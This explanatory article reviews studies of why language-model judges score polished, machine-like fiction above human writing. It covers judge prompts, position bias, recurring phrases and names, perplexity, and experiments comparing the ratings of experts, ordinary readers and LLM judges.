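# Why language model judges favor polished, machine-like prose in creative writing

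## How language models grade fiction, and what machine-like prose looks like

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Many people use them to write stories. Researchers and AI companies also use them to grade stories, because human readers are slow and expensive and often disagree. A model prompted to score a text, or to choose the better of two, is called an LLM judge.

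In several experiments, LLM judges have scored machine-written or ornate prose above human writing, sometimes when skilled readers disagreed. These scores matter because developers use them to rank models and train new ones. To explain the judges' preference, we need to understand how they grade writing and which habits make prose machine-like.

### How an LLM judge works

The judge's instructions are in ordinary language. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) reused the wording that earlier researchers had written for human raters: a short description of the task, a story fragment, and a question such as how enjoyable the fragment is, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model replied in free text, and a few simple rules extracted the score. Later prompts are often stricter. One in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*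 (2026) requires the reply to be a single integer from 0 to 9.

Many prompts include a rubric, a list of criteria for the grade. In *Antislop*, a project to remove overused phrases from model writing, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 grade stories on formatting, coherence, repetition and overall quality. They had Claude Sonnet 4 grade much longer stories, of about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A rubric narrows what the judge considers, but a grade for an item like "overall quality" still depends mostly on the judge's taste. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that scores also shift with the order in which the prompt lists the possible grades or the criteria.

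A judge can score a single text or compare two. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), developers mostly use comparisons to collect preferences for training, and single scores when they need an absolute grade. Single scores are hard to compare across judges because one model may grade more generously than another. Comparisons avoid this problem but introduce an order effect, in which judges tend to favor the text in a certain position, first or second, regardless of its content.

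The effect of presentation order can be large. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) showed three small models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The verdict did not reverse as it should have in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for a small Llama model. *BayesJudge* (2026) ran a similar check with summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that changed when the texts were swapped. In 794 of these it preferred whichever text came second, and in only one did it prefer whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 142 such verdicts, which favored one position less heavily.

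The usual remedy for the order effect is to ask the judge twice, with the texts swapped, and count contradictory verdicts as a tie, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that the effect is strongest when the two texts are close in quality. Two competent stories usually are, so any experiment on fiction needs this step. Swapping does not correct a bias toward a style of prose or toward longer texts, because style and length stay with the story when its position changes.

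The most familiar use of these verdicts is benchmarking, as in Paech and colleagues' long-story test. Researchers also use them to filter texts, keeping only those that a model has scored in a certain way. In training, the judge's verdict serves as a reward. *Open Rubric System* (2026) turns criterion-by-criterion comparisons into a signal for reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Some developers train a separate reward model solely to output a quality score. A judge's quirks of taste distort rankings in a benchmark, but in training they also change how the next model writes.

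### The habits of machine-like prose

"Machine-like prose" here means writing with the habits typical of chat models, whoever wrote it. The following passage, invented for illustration, has more of them than a real story of the same length would:

> Mara climbed the lighthouse stairs, one hand trailing along the cold stone, her heart hammering against her ribs. The clock had stopped the night her father died. It was not silence that filled the room, but memory. "Maybe broken things are only waiting," she said, her voice barely above a whisper. She wound the spring. Far below, the sea exhaled — slow, patient, forgiving — and a tapestry of light spread across the water. For the first time in years, Mara understood that grief was not an ending. It was another way of keeping watch.

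Recurring names and settings are the easiest habits to count. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models with bare requests such as "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same eleven words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of stories, "Elias" in 26.5% and "Mara" in 16.7%. Names still recur when prompts are more detailed. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) asked 20 models for stories built around five given images. On average, a model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its named characters. Telling the models to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference. Forbidding 20 names cut the most common name's share to 8%, but the models then repeated other names, such as "Hemlock" in the stories of Google's Gemma.

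Vocabulary changes faster. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) found "tapestry" in 23% of its GPT-4o texts, at 155 times the human rate. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tested eighteen more recent models on emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat, and the typical model used "tapestry" and "delve" no more often than people do. The models still used far more em dashes, averaging between 1.5 and 16.5 per thousand words, while the highest rate in any of the human collections was 0.041. Part of that gap comes from the comparison texts, which were old emails, blogs, tweets and chat messages whose writers seldom typed em dashes. None of the tasks was fiction, so models may still overuse "tapestry" there.

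Paech and colleagues identified stock phrases such as the hammering heart and the near-whisper by counting. In 2,000 pieces of creative writing by a 2025 Gemma model, the word sequence "heart hammered ribs" (with small words removed) was 1,192 times as frequent as in human text. A ratio this large depends as much on how rarely people write the phrase as on how often the model does, and a reader will notice the phrase only if it turns up in many texts. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares larger samples, of about eight million words each. The machine text had 46,260 distinct words and the human text 122,758, and the machine text also repeated longer word sequences more often. Roongta and colleagues, however, measured higher lexical diversity in all eighteen of their models than in the human texts. Both results can hold, since a model may vary its words within one text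 and reuse the same words in the next.

Two sentence patterns recur in the passage. One denies one thing in order to assert another, as in "not silence but memory" and "not an ending but a way of keeping watch." Paech and colleagues found the English form "It's not X, it's Y" up to 6.3 times as often in model writing as in human writing. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Mandarin equivalent appeared in answers from five commercial models at 2.5 to 9.2 times the human density. It classed 52.8% of 307 model uses as correct but unneeded, most often because nothing in the context had suggested the denied idea or because the answer had already dealt with it. Among 33 human uses, the share was 33.3%.

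The other pattern is the trailing participle ("one hand trailing along the cold stone"). GPT-4o used such clauses at 5.3 times the human rate in Reinhart and colleagues' data. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that every model it tested still overuses them, except the Qwen models when writing fiction.

Storytelling habits are harder to count than words. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) took 10,272 published human stories, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five recent models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. A separate run of Gemini 3 Flash, rather than human readers, then answered a long list of questions about every story. Human checks on 240 of its answers agreed well with the model.

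| Share of stories in which... | Human authors | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| the narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| dialogue serves philosophical debate | 34% | 59% |
| emotion shows mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| there are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| the protagonist's choice resolves the plot | 46% | 69% |
| the resolution is inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |

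Mara's hammering heart, her closing insight about grief and her peace with it are all examples of features in this table. The gaps between human and machine writing are wide, but human writers use these features too. Half of the published stories state their theme through the narrator, so a stated theme alone isn't enough to identify a story as machine-written.

These habits also remain after line editing. Russell and colleagues had clichés and purple passages rewritten in 278 of Gemini's stories, and a classifier that used only narrative choices still distinguished the edited stories from human ones almost as well as before. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), a study of characters in short stories, also finds that models tie up loose ends and let their characters change, for example from sad to joyful, more often than human authors do.

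"Uplifting endings" is the least precise of the traits usually attributed to machine-written fiction. The closest thing Russell and colleagues measured was acceptance, and a character can accept something terrible. Other studies suggest that models tend to make stories more positive. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that characters in machine-written science fiction had friendlier relationships than those in human stories. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) found that models followed the emotional tone of their human partners but made it more positive. Yet by Russell and colleagues' labels, 88% of Gemini's stories had bleak and oppressive settings.

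Much of this style seems to arise in post-training, the stage that turns a plain text predictor (a "base model") into a helpful assistant. Reinhart and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3, and the base versions stayed much closer to human grammar and vocabulary. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) gives an example with three continuations of the same uncanny story. On a measure of emotional charge, the human continuation scored 49.4%, the base model's 41.7% and the post-trained model's 17.0%.

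Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo 3's public training data for their eleven words. Only 3,053 of its 78,958 post-training stories contained any of them. The share rose from 3.0% in the example answers that the model first imitates to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. It remains unexplained how so few stories came to dominate the output. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves the lighthouse as a safe choice, but they did not test this.

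### Perplexity: a measure of familiarity

If judges favor this kind of prose, one possible reason is that they find it familiar. Perplexity gives that idea a number. As a model reads a text, it assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. The perplexity of the text is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N] )

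Here N is the number of tokens and p₁, p₂, … are their probabilities. If a model gives the four tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average is about 1.04, and the exponential of that average, the perplexity, is about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A stranger phrase with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.05 has a perplexity of about 14.1, five times as high, because each token is a fifth as probable.

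Low perplexity means that a text is predictable to a particular model, and a different model will give the same text a different score. Perplexity does not measure quality. Based on experiments on self-preference, the tendency of a judge to score its own output higher than other readers do, researchers have suggested that judges favor low-perplexity text no matter who wrote it. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes this as a preference for familiar text over factually better text.

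### An early test: ChatGPT, English teachers and GPT-2

In the first well-known trial of LLM judges on fiction, the judges favored human writing. Chiang and Lee paired 200 stories that people had posted on the Reddit forum WritingPrompts with 200 stories on the same prompts by GPT-2, a 2019 model that they had trained further on stories from the forum. Three certified English teachers and four language models rated every story for grammar, cohesiveness, enjoyment and relevance to the prompt. These were the average scores, out of 5, on two of the questions:

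| Evaluator | Enjoyable: human | Enjoyable: GPT-2 | Cohesive: human | Cohesive: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English teachers | 3.78 | 2.59 | 4.29 | 3.19 |
| ChatGPT | 2.44 | 1.59 | 3.55 | 2.48 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.99 | 3.84 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
| text-curie-001 | 2.85 | 2.86 | 2.82 | 2.82 |

ChatGPT graded more harshly than the teachers but rated the human stories higher by a similar margin. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 also rated them higher, but by a much smaller margin. The weaker text-curie-001 hardly distinguished the two groups, and the fourth model, T0, didn't distinguish them consistently.

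The models and teachers agreed less about single stories than about groups of stories. Chiang and Lee computed Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters rank the stories the same way and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. It was about 0.2 for enjoyment and 0.4 for relevance between text-davinci-003 and the teachers. The teachers barely agreed with each other on which stories were enjoyable, so no judge could have matched them closely. Anticipating later findings, Chiang and Lee also noted that ChatGPT tended to give low enjoyment scores to violent or rude stories, which they attributed to its safety training.

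So language model judges do not favor all machine text. Both the teachers and ChatGPT gave GPT-2's stories low scores for coherence, and GPT-2 had none of the post-training that gives chat models their polish. The later disputes are about fluent text, where coherence no longer distinguishes human stories from machine ones.

### Three claims to keep apart

The common complaint about LLM judges combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that judges favor machine-like prose. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of stories in which the preferred story was known. The models did much worse when a human had written the preferred story and a machine the other than when machines had written both. This suggests a preference for machine text, but whole stories differ in many ways, and the test does not isolate which differences affected the scores.

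Peng and colleagues tested whether language model judges favor the "not X, but Y" construction. They took answers that contained it, made copies with the "not X" half deleted, and showed both versions to two judges in both orders. On a scale where 0.5 is a tie, Claude Sonnet 5.5 favored the original at 0.630 even where the context gave no reason to deny X. GPT-6.1-sol also favored the original, but only slightly, at 0.519. Neither judge's preference was stronger where the denial was needed. The answers were to Chinese prompts of many kinds, so the result is only indirect evidence about fiction.

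The second claim, that readers do not share the preference, is contested. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports an experiment in which people found human-written endings more surprising and liked them better. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) cites another in which readers rated machine stories as more absorbing. *Fabula* (2026) reports that professional writers complain of clichés, missing subtext and moralistic endings, and models from 2023 did poorly on the expert tests in *Art or Artifice?* However, writers are not typical readers. If ordinary readers like the same prose as the judges, calling the judges' preference an error means siding with the experts over those readers.

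The third claim is that familiarity causes the preference. It could be false even if the other two are true, because judges may be responding to length, or to metaphors and rare words as signs of literary effort. To support the claim, an experiment has to show that a judge's scores rise as its own perplexity on the text falls, with the other features of the prose held fixed. Ornate writing is a good test case because rare words and strained metaphors are often hard to predict, so a judge that rewarded familiarity alone should score it lower.

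## Five-sentence stories graded by experts, ordinary readers and language models

In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) had three groups score the same stories: two people with some training in writing, 96 people recruited without regard to training, and three language models. The two trained readers preferred stories by people. The other two groups preferred stories by machines, and the language models did so by a wider margin.

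### The task and the raters

The writing task comes from psychology, where researchers use it to measure creativity. The writer must use three cue words in a creative story of at most five sentences. Ismayilzada and colleagues used four sets of cue words, two with words close in meaning ("stamp, letter, send" and "petrol, diesel, pump") and two with words far apart in meaning ("gloom, payment, exist" and "organ, empire, comply"). The instructions ruled out the obvious plot for each set, such as stamping a letter and sending it.

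Ismayilzada and colleagues recruited 60 UK residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and dropped one for not following the instructions. They also used 60 language models from 2024 or earlier, ranging from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet down to a Llama model with one billion parameters. One of the models was specialized for programming. Each person and each model wrote a story for every set of words. After discarding stories with fewer than three or more than seven sentences, the researchers had 431 left, 208 by people and 223 by models.

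All raters scored the stories for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one. The human raters were not told who wrote the stories.

The "experts" were two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience who had no other role in the study, and both read all 431 stories. The 96 general readers came from Prolific, like the writers, and rated 273 of the stories. Five readers rated each of these, and the analysis uses the median. The language model judges were versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. They rated all 431 stories, and the analysis averages their scores.

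The three language models agreed with each other more closely than the people did. Their intraclass correlation, where 1 means complete agreement, was 0.86 to 0.94 for the four quality scores. The experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 depending on the question, and the general readers from 0.43 to 0.71. The models came from three different companies, so their shared preference can't be specific to one product.

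### The scores

Ismayilzada and colleagues report these average scores, out of 5:

| | Experts: human | Experts: machine | General readers: human | General readers: machine | LLM judges: human | LLM judges: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.58 | 2.33 | 2.45 | 3.65 | 2.41 | 4.26 |
| Originality | 3.96 | 2.70 | 2.48 | 3.47 | 2.33 | 4.22 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 1.68 | 2.21 | 2.96 | 2.01 | 3.74 |
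| Effectiveness | 3.87 | 2.17 | 2.70 | 3.33 | 2.86 | 4.14 |

For creativity, the experts rated the human stories 1.25 points higher than the machine stories. General readers rated the machine stories higher by about 1.2 points, and the language model judges did so by 1.85 points. The judges' gap was wider than the general readers' almost entirely because the judges scored the machine stories higher. On every scale, the two groups' scores for the human stories were within 0.2 points of each other, but the judges gave the machine stories 0.6 to 0.8 points more than the general readers did.

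Self-preference in the strict sense can explain little of this. Only eight of the 60 machine writers belonged to the Claude, Gemini or GPT families, so the judges were mostly scoring the work of unrelated models. They preferred machine text in general, including text by weak writers, since the average of 4.26 covers all the models, even the very small ones.

The four scales overlap, especially for the language model judges. Their scores on the different scales correlated at 0.92 to 0.99, so a judge asked separately about originality, surprise and effectiveness gave almost the same answer each time. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.89 for the experts and 0.64 to 0.74 for the general readers. Because of this overlap, Ismayilzada and colleagues analyzed only the creativity scores further.

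### Guesses at authorship

The experts correctly identified whether a human or a machine wrote a story 94% of the time, the general readers 81% and the judges 71%. The general readers usually recognized the machine stories and still rated them as more creative, so their preference did not come from mistaking machine stories for human work.

The general readers' comments seem at odds with their scores. Asked how they told the two kinds of story apart, they described machine stories as "wordy," "hard to read" and full of "pointless adjectives." They described human stories as "relatable," "easier to follow" and "more enjoyable," but also as "mundane." These readers may have taken "creative" to mean inventive and far from everyday life. A reader can find a story about an enchanted stamp tiresome and still give it a high mark for creativity. None of the four scales measured how much the reader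 enjoyed the story, so the scores do not show that ordinary readers liked the machine stories better.

The experts were not told who wrote each story, but they could nearly always tell. If recognizing a story as machine-made led them to score it lower, some of the 1.25-point gap reflects their opinion of machines rather than of the writing. The experiment cannot separate the two, because the same people guessed the author and scored the story.

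### Repeated phrases and shared themes

The experts had plenty of clues. Ismayilzada and colleagues counted the most common five-word sequences in each group of stories:

| Sequence | Written by | Count |
|---|---|---|
| "in the heart of the" | Models | 33 |
| "in the heart of a" | Models | 20 |
| "the heart of a bustling" | Models | 13 |
| "once upon a time in" | Models | 11 |
| "a stamp from my collection" | People | 2 |
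| "went to the petrol station" | People | 2 |
| "hard to comply with the" | People | 2 |
| "all she felt was gloom" | People | 2 |

No sequence from the human stories occurs more than twice, and those that repeat each contain one of the cue words, which every writer had to use. The phrases the models repeat are unrelated to the cue words. "In the heart of the" and "in the heart of a" together appear 53 times in 223 stories, although 60 different models wrote the stories.

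The plots of the machine stories were also alike. When Ismayilzada and colleagues grouped the stories by similarity of meaning, the human stories formed many more groups than the machine stories. GPT-4 summarized the machine collection as stories about magical transformations or mysterious transactions, and the human collection as stories about human nature, relationships and responsibilities. The models wrote longer stories with more complicated sentences and more nouns and adjectives, usually in the third person, while the people wrote almost exclusively in the first or second person.

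### What predicted the scores

Ismayilzada and colleagues then used regression to examine which features of a story went with a high creativity score. This statistical method estimates how the score changes with one feature while the others stay the same. In the table, a positive number means the score rises with the feature, and a negative number means it falls. An asterisk marks results that would be unlikely by chance (p < 0.05).

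| Predictor | What it measures | Experts | General readers | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity | How different the story's meaning is from that of other stories on the same cue words | 0.56* | −0.32* | −0.58* |
| Lexical diversity | How seldom words and word sequences recur within the story | 0.09* | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Novelty | How far the spread of meanings among the story's words departs from the overall average | −0.03 | −0.20* | −0.21* |
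| Surprise | How much that spread changes from one sentence to the next | 0.09* | −0.08 | −0.08* |
| Syntactic complexity | How deeply phrases are nested inside sentences | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Lexical complexity | The number of different words in the story | 0.03 | 0.37* | 0.42* |

The experts' scores rose with semantic diversity, while the language model judges' scores fell with it by about the same amount. The judges' scores also rose with the number of different words, which made almost no difference to the experts' scores. General readers' scores showed the same pattern as the judges', but more weakly.

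Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that experts respond to variety and surprise, while judges and untrained readers mistake linguistic complexity for creativity. The claim about complexity depends heavily on calling one measure "lexical complexity." That measure counts different words, so it rises with almost any increase in length, and a long story in plain English can easily score higher than a short one full of rare words. Syntactic complexity, which is closer to what most people mean by complicated prose, did not predict ratings in any group. At most, the regression suggests that judges like longer stories, and it does not show that they like ornate ones.

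### Whether the predictors stand in for authorship

The larger problem is that the two important predictors, length and diversity, also separate human stories from machine stories. Machine stories were longer and more alike, so any rater who preferred them, for whatever reason, would appear to reward length and punish diversity.

The formula for semantic diversity shows why. An embedding model turns each story into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two stories is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists. The semantic diversity of a story s is its average distance from the other N − 1 stories on the same cue words:

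semantic diversity(s) = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ [1 − similarity(s, s′)]

Suppose that 50 people and 50 models have written stories for one set of words. Any two machine stories are 0.10 apart, and every other pair is 0.20 apart. Each human story then has a diversity of 0.20, while each machine story has a diversity of about 0.15, because 49 of the other 99 stories are only 0.10 away from it. You could tell from the diversity score alone whether a person or a model wrote a story. Real stories vary more, but the score still carries much of the same information.

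A judge that scored stories only on whether they were in the third person, and favored those that were, would give the machine stories higher marks, because the models tended to write in the third person and the people tended not to. The regression does not include narrative person, so it would suggest that the judge penalizes diversity and rewards length, although neither affects its scores.

Running the regression separately on the human stories and the machine stories would be a better test. If the judges' scores still fell as diversity rose within each group, authorship could not be the reason. Ismayilzada and colleagues report only the combined analysis.

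The psychologists who assembled the cue words also measured how far apart in meaning the words within a story are (Johnson, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023, *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)*). They compared the results with ratings from several kinds of reader, including undergraduates, English teachers and experts, and the correlation was between 0.45 and 0.50 for every group. This measure differs from semantic diversity, which compares a story with others. Still, if experts and novices had opposite tastes in this respect, their correlations should have differed. The similar results make it more likely that the opposite signs in Ismayilzada and colleagues' regression come from mixing human and machine stories.

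### Two experts who read everything

The study provides a lot of evidence about these stories but, with only two experts, little about experts in general. The p-values reflect the number of stories, and adding more stories would not show whether a third expert would agree. Ismayilzada and colleagues cite two as the minimum for raters of this kind and suggest that professional writers might be more reliable.

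The experts also read many more stories than the general readers did. Each expert read all 431 stories, while the general readers produced five ratings for each of 273 stories, or 1,365 ratings, which is about 14 stories per person. Someone who reads 14 stories may see "in the heart of a bustling" once and find it atmospheric, but someone who reads 223 machine stories will see it many times. Some of the experts' low scores could therefore be due to repetition, which general readers had little chance to notice. If so, an ordinary reader who read the whole collection might agree with the experts.

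A language model judge that sees one story at a time is even less able to notice repetition. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), which uses very short stories built on three cue words, the judge has to decide whether a premise is "fresh and unexpected" from only the task and a single story. It can recognize a premise that is stale in literature generally, but it can't detect that dozens of other models have just answered the same prompt with the same premise.

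The judges may not be mistaken to give a machine story a decent score, since it may deserve one when read alone. The same story may look poor as one of two hundred, which is the case that a magazine editor or benchmark designer usually cares about.

### Later experiments with similar tasks

A later experiment is directly relevant to length. In *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts*, Haim, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reused 997 human stories that Johnson and colleagues had collected with seven sets of cue words, including the four described above. They had GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model, write 1,071 stories each. Each model then rated the human stories and its own.

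Both models favored their own stories. Length could explain GPT-3.5's preference, since its stories averaged 121 words and the human stories 71. But Sonnet's stories averaged only 54 words, so a preference for longer stories cannot explain why it favored them. Based on the counts Haim and colleagues report for their statistical models, Sonnet gave a 4 or 5 in about 86% of its ratings of its own stories and about 61% of its ratings of the human ones.

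Among the human-written stories, where differences between human and machine authors can't affect the result, word count was the most useful feature for predicting the human raters' scores, even though they were told not to focus too much on length. It was less useful for predicting Sonnet's scores. So language models are not alone in preferring longer stories, and the preference may be weaker in newer model judges than in older ones.

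Each model compared human stories only with its own, so the results do not distinguish a preference for its own writing from a preference for machine text in general. No people rated the machine stories, so the experiment does not show whether readers would have disagreed with the models about them.

On the human stories, where both sets of ratings exist, agreement was poor. The correlation with the human raters was 0.40 for GPT-3.5 and only 0.16 for Sonnet, the newer model. In one story, a man about to leave on a cruise finds a gun in his wife's luggage. She admits she was planning to kill him, and he is delighted, because he was planning to kill her. All four human raters gave it a 5. Sonnet's average was 4 and GPT-3.5's was 2. The low score may be related to the murder plot, since Chiang and Lee also found that ChatGPT marked down violent stories.

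The stories that GPT-3.5 gave full marks (a 5) are quite different. One begins "In the heart of an ancient empire" and is about a girl whose organ music teaches everyone that true power lies in harmony and unity. Another, written from the same cue words, begins "In the heart of a vast empire" and also has an organist whose music unites the people.

A later study of a stronger model partly matched the experts' ratings. In *Human vs. LLM Creativity* (2026), five trained graduate students scored Chinese speculative fiction by 25 university students and 79 pieces by GPT-5. They rated the human work more original, as Ismayilzada and colleagues' experts had, but GPT-5's work more effective, meaning that it carried out the task and communicated its message better. In the earlier experiment, machine stories trailed human ones most on effectiveness, by 1.70 points. The difference may be due to the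 models, since the earlier experiment averaged scores over 60 models from 2024 or earlier, many of them small, which is a much lower standard than GPT-5. The human writers in both experiments were amateurs, so neither experiment shows how machine stories compare with professional fiction.

Studies disagree on whether ordinary readers share the judges' preference. In *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor* (2025), 60 university students in China and the Netherlands rated human stories as more original than machine stories, while Ismayilzada and colleagues' general readers did the opposite. The AI raters, ChatGPT 3.5 and the Chinese model Kimi, showed no preference on originality but rated machine stories as more appropriate to the task. That experiment used only 16 stories, half of which the writers had been told to make uncreative, so it is weak evidence against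 a study of several hundred. But *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a gap between readers and judges, and a larger one. People found human and machine stories from a Reddit experiment largely equal in quality, while the LLM judge strongly favored the machine ones.

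## Reddit stories against stories by five recent models

The five-sentence stories came from models released in 2024 or earlier. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested longer stories by five models from 2025. Human readers gave the machine stories the higher average score on ten of eleven questions, but only two of these differences were statistically significant. A language model judge favored the machine stories on all eleven, usually by a wider margin. This judge mostly exaggerated a small difference in the readers' own scores, whereas the judges in the five-sentence experiment contradicted the experts.

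### The stories and the raters

The human stories came from WritingPrompts, a collection of 303,358 stories that Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) gathered from the Reddit forum of the same name for *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*. They removed bot posts and stories shorter than 30 words but did not select for quality. Tutone and colleagues drew 100 of these stories at random, so they compared the models' stories with ordinary forum posts, possibly including unpopular ones.

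They then drew 100 other prompts from the collection and gave 20 each to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Because the two sets of prompts differ, no human story shares a premise with a machine story. Random selection should make the sets similar overall, but some of the difference in scores could come from one set having better premises.

The models had to write between 200 and 500 words, while stories in the full Reddit collection average 734.5 words. Tutone and colleagues do not report the length of their human sample, but if it was typical of the collection, the human stories were longer than the machine ones. In that case, the judge's preference here could not be explained by a preference for length, which was a likely factor in the five-sentence experiment.

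The human raters were 115 volunteers, including professors, students and people outside universities. A website showed them one random story at a time, and they could stop whenever they liked. They gave 441 ratings, about 2.2 per story and fewer than four per person. Of the 115, 105 were native Italian speakers, and every story was available in English and Italian.

The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in late 2024 and anyone can download. It scored each quality in a separate conversation because, in an early attempt, asking for all eleven scores in one reply had made them too similar. The researchers ran the whole process three times. Neither the readers nor the judge knew who had written each story.

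### The scores

These are the average scores, from 1 to 5. An asterisk marks the two qualities on which the readers' scores for human and machine stories differed significantly (p < 0.05). The judge's scores differed significantly on all eleven.

| Quality | What it covers | People: human | People: machine | Judge: human | Judge: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity* | A genuine, personal voice | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
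| Effectiveness | Entertaining the reader and satisfying the prompt | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration* | Rich detail and development | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | Smooth language and logical flow | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | Variety of perspectives or themes | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | A fresh central idea | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | An unusual approach, free of clichés | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
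| Surprise | Unexpected turns | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | A valid response to the request | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | An enriching or moving read | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | Overall ingenuity and imagination | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

On six of the eleven qualities, the judge gave every machine story a perfect 5. One of the six was originality, although the judge's instructions defined it partly as avoiding clichés.

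The judge's scores are higher than the readers' for both groups of stories, but part of that difference comes from the prompt, which set 5 as the score for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality. A story with one obvious plot twist could earn a 5 for surprise, even if a reader comparing it with other stories would give it a 3. The gap between the scores for human and machine stories is therefore more informative than how high the scores are.

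On average across the eleven qualities, readers scored the machine stories 0.14 points higher than the human stories, and the judge scored them 0.40 points higher. The gaps varied by quality. On novelty, the judge's gap was 0.70 and the readers' was 0.15. On creativity, the two gaps were almost the same (0.10 and 0.11). On elaboration, the readers' gap was larger, at 0.37 against the judge's 0.14. But the judge gave the human stories 4.86 for elaboration, which left little room to score the machine stories higher, so its gap may understate its preference.

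The ceiling also explains why a gap of 0.10 on creativity can be significant for the judge when a gap of 0.11 is not significant for the readers. The judge's creativity scores hardly vary, while the readers' vary a great deal, so a small difference between the groups is easier to detect in the judge's scores.

The data suggest that readers saw no large difference in quality between the two sets, a weaker claim than Tutone and colleagues' conclusion that readers found them largely indistinguishable. Given the standard errors, the study could easily have missed a real gap of up to about a quarter of a point. The two significant results are also weaker evidence than they appear, because making eleven comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. Neither would remain significant under the strictest standard correction, Bonferroni's, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number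 of comparisons.

On average, readers rated the human stories higher only on surprise, and that difference was not significant either. Surprise was also the only quality on which the judge and the readers leaned in opposite directions.

### Authenticity and the Italian translations

Readers unexpectedly gave the machine stories the higher score for authenticity, defined as whether a text had its own heartfelt style or seemed "mechanical, artificial, or copied."

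Translation may be partly responsible. Each of the five models translated its own stories into Italian, while Gemini 3 Pro translated all the human ones, so Italian readers saw the amateur writers' stories in Gemini's wording. If the translation made the writers' voices less distinctive, it would have lowered the human stories' authenticity scores. It could also have raised their fluency scores by removing spelling mistakes and awkward grammar, which are common in Fan and colleagues' collection.

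These effects work in opposite directions, so the experiment cannot show whether people who read only the English originals would have preferred the machine stories by a larger or smaller margin. The website recorded which language each rater used, so separate averages for the English and Italian ratings would help answer this, although the English group might be small because so few raters were native English speakers.

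### Why "self-preference" is the wrong term

The experiment found that the judge, Llama 3.3, preferred machine text. Tutone and colleagues call this "self-preference," but the term does not strictly apply, because Llama 3.3 wrote none of the stories. The five models that wrote the machine stories came from five companies other than Meta.

The researchers suggest that the judge, Llama 3.3, favors writing that resembles its own. That may be true, but testing it would have required including Llama 3.3's own stories in the comparison. If the judge had scored those stories further above the other models' stories than other judges did, that would have shown an additional preference for its own work.

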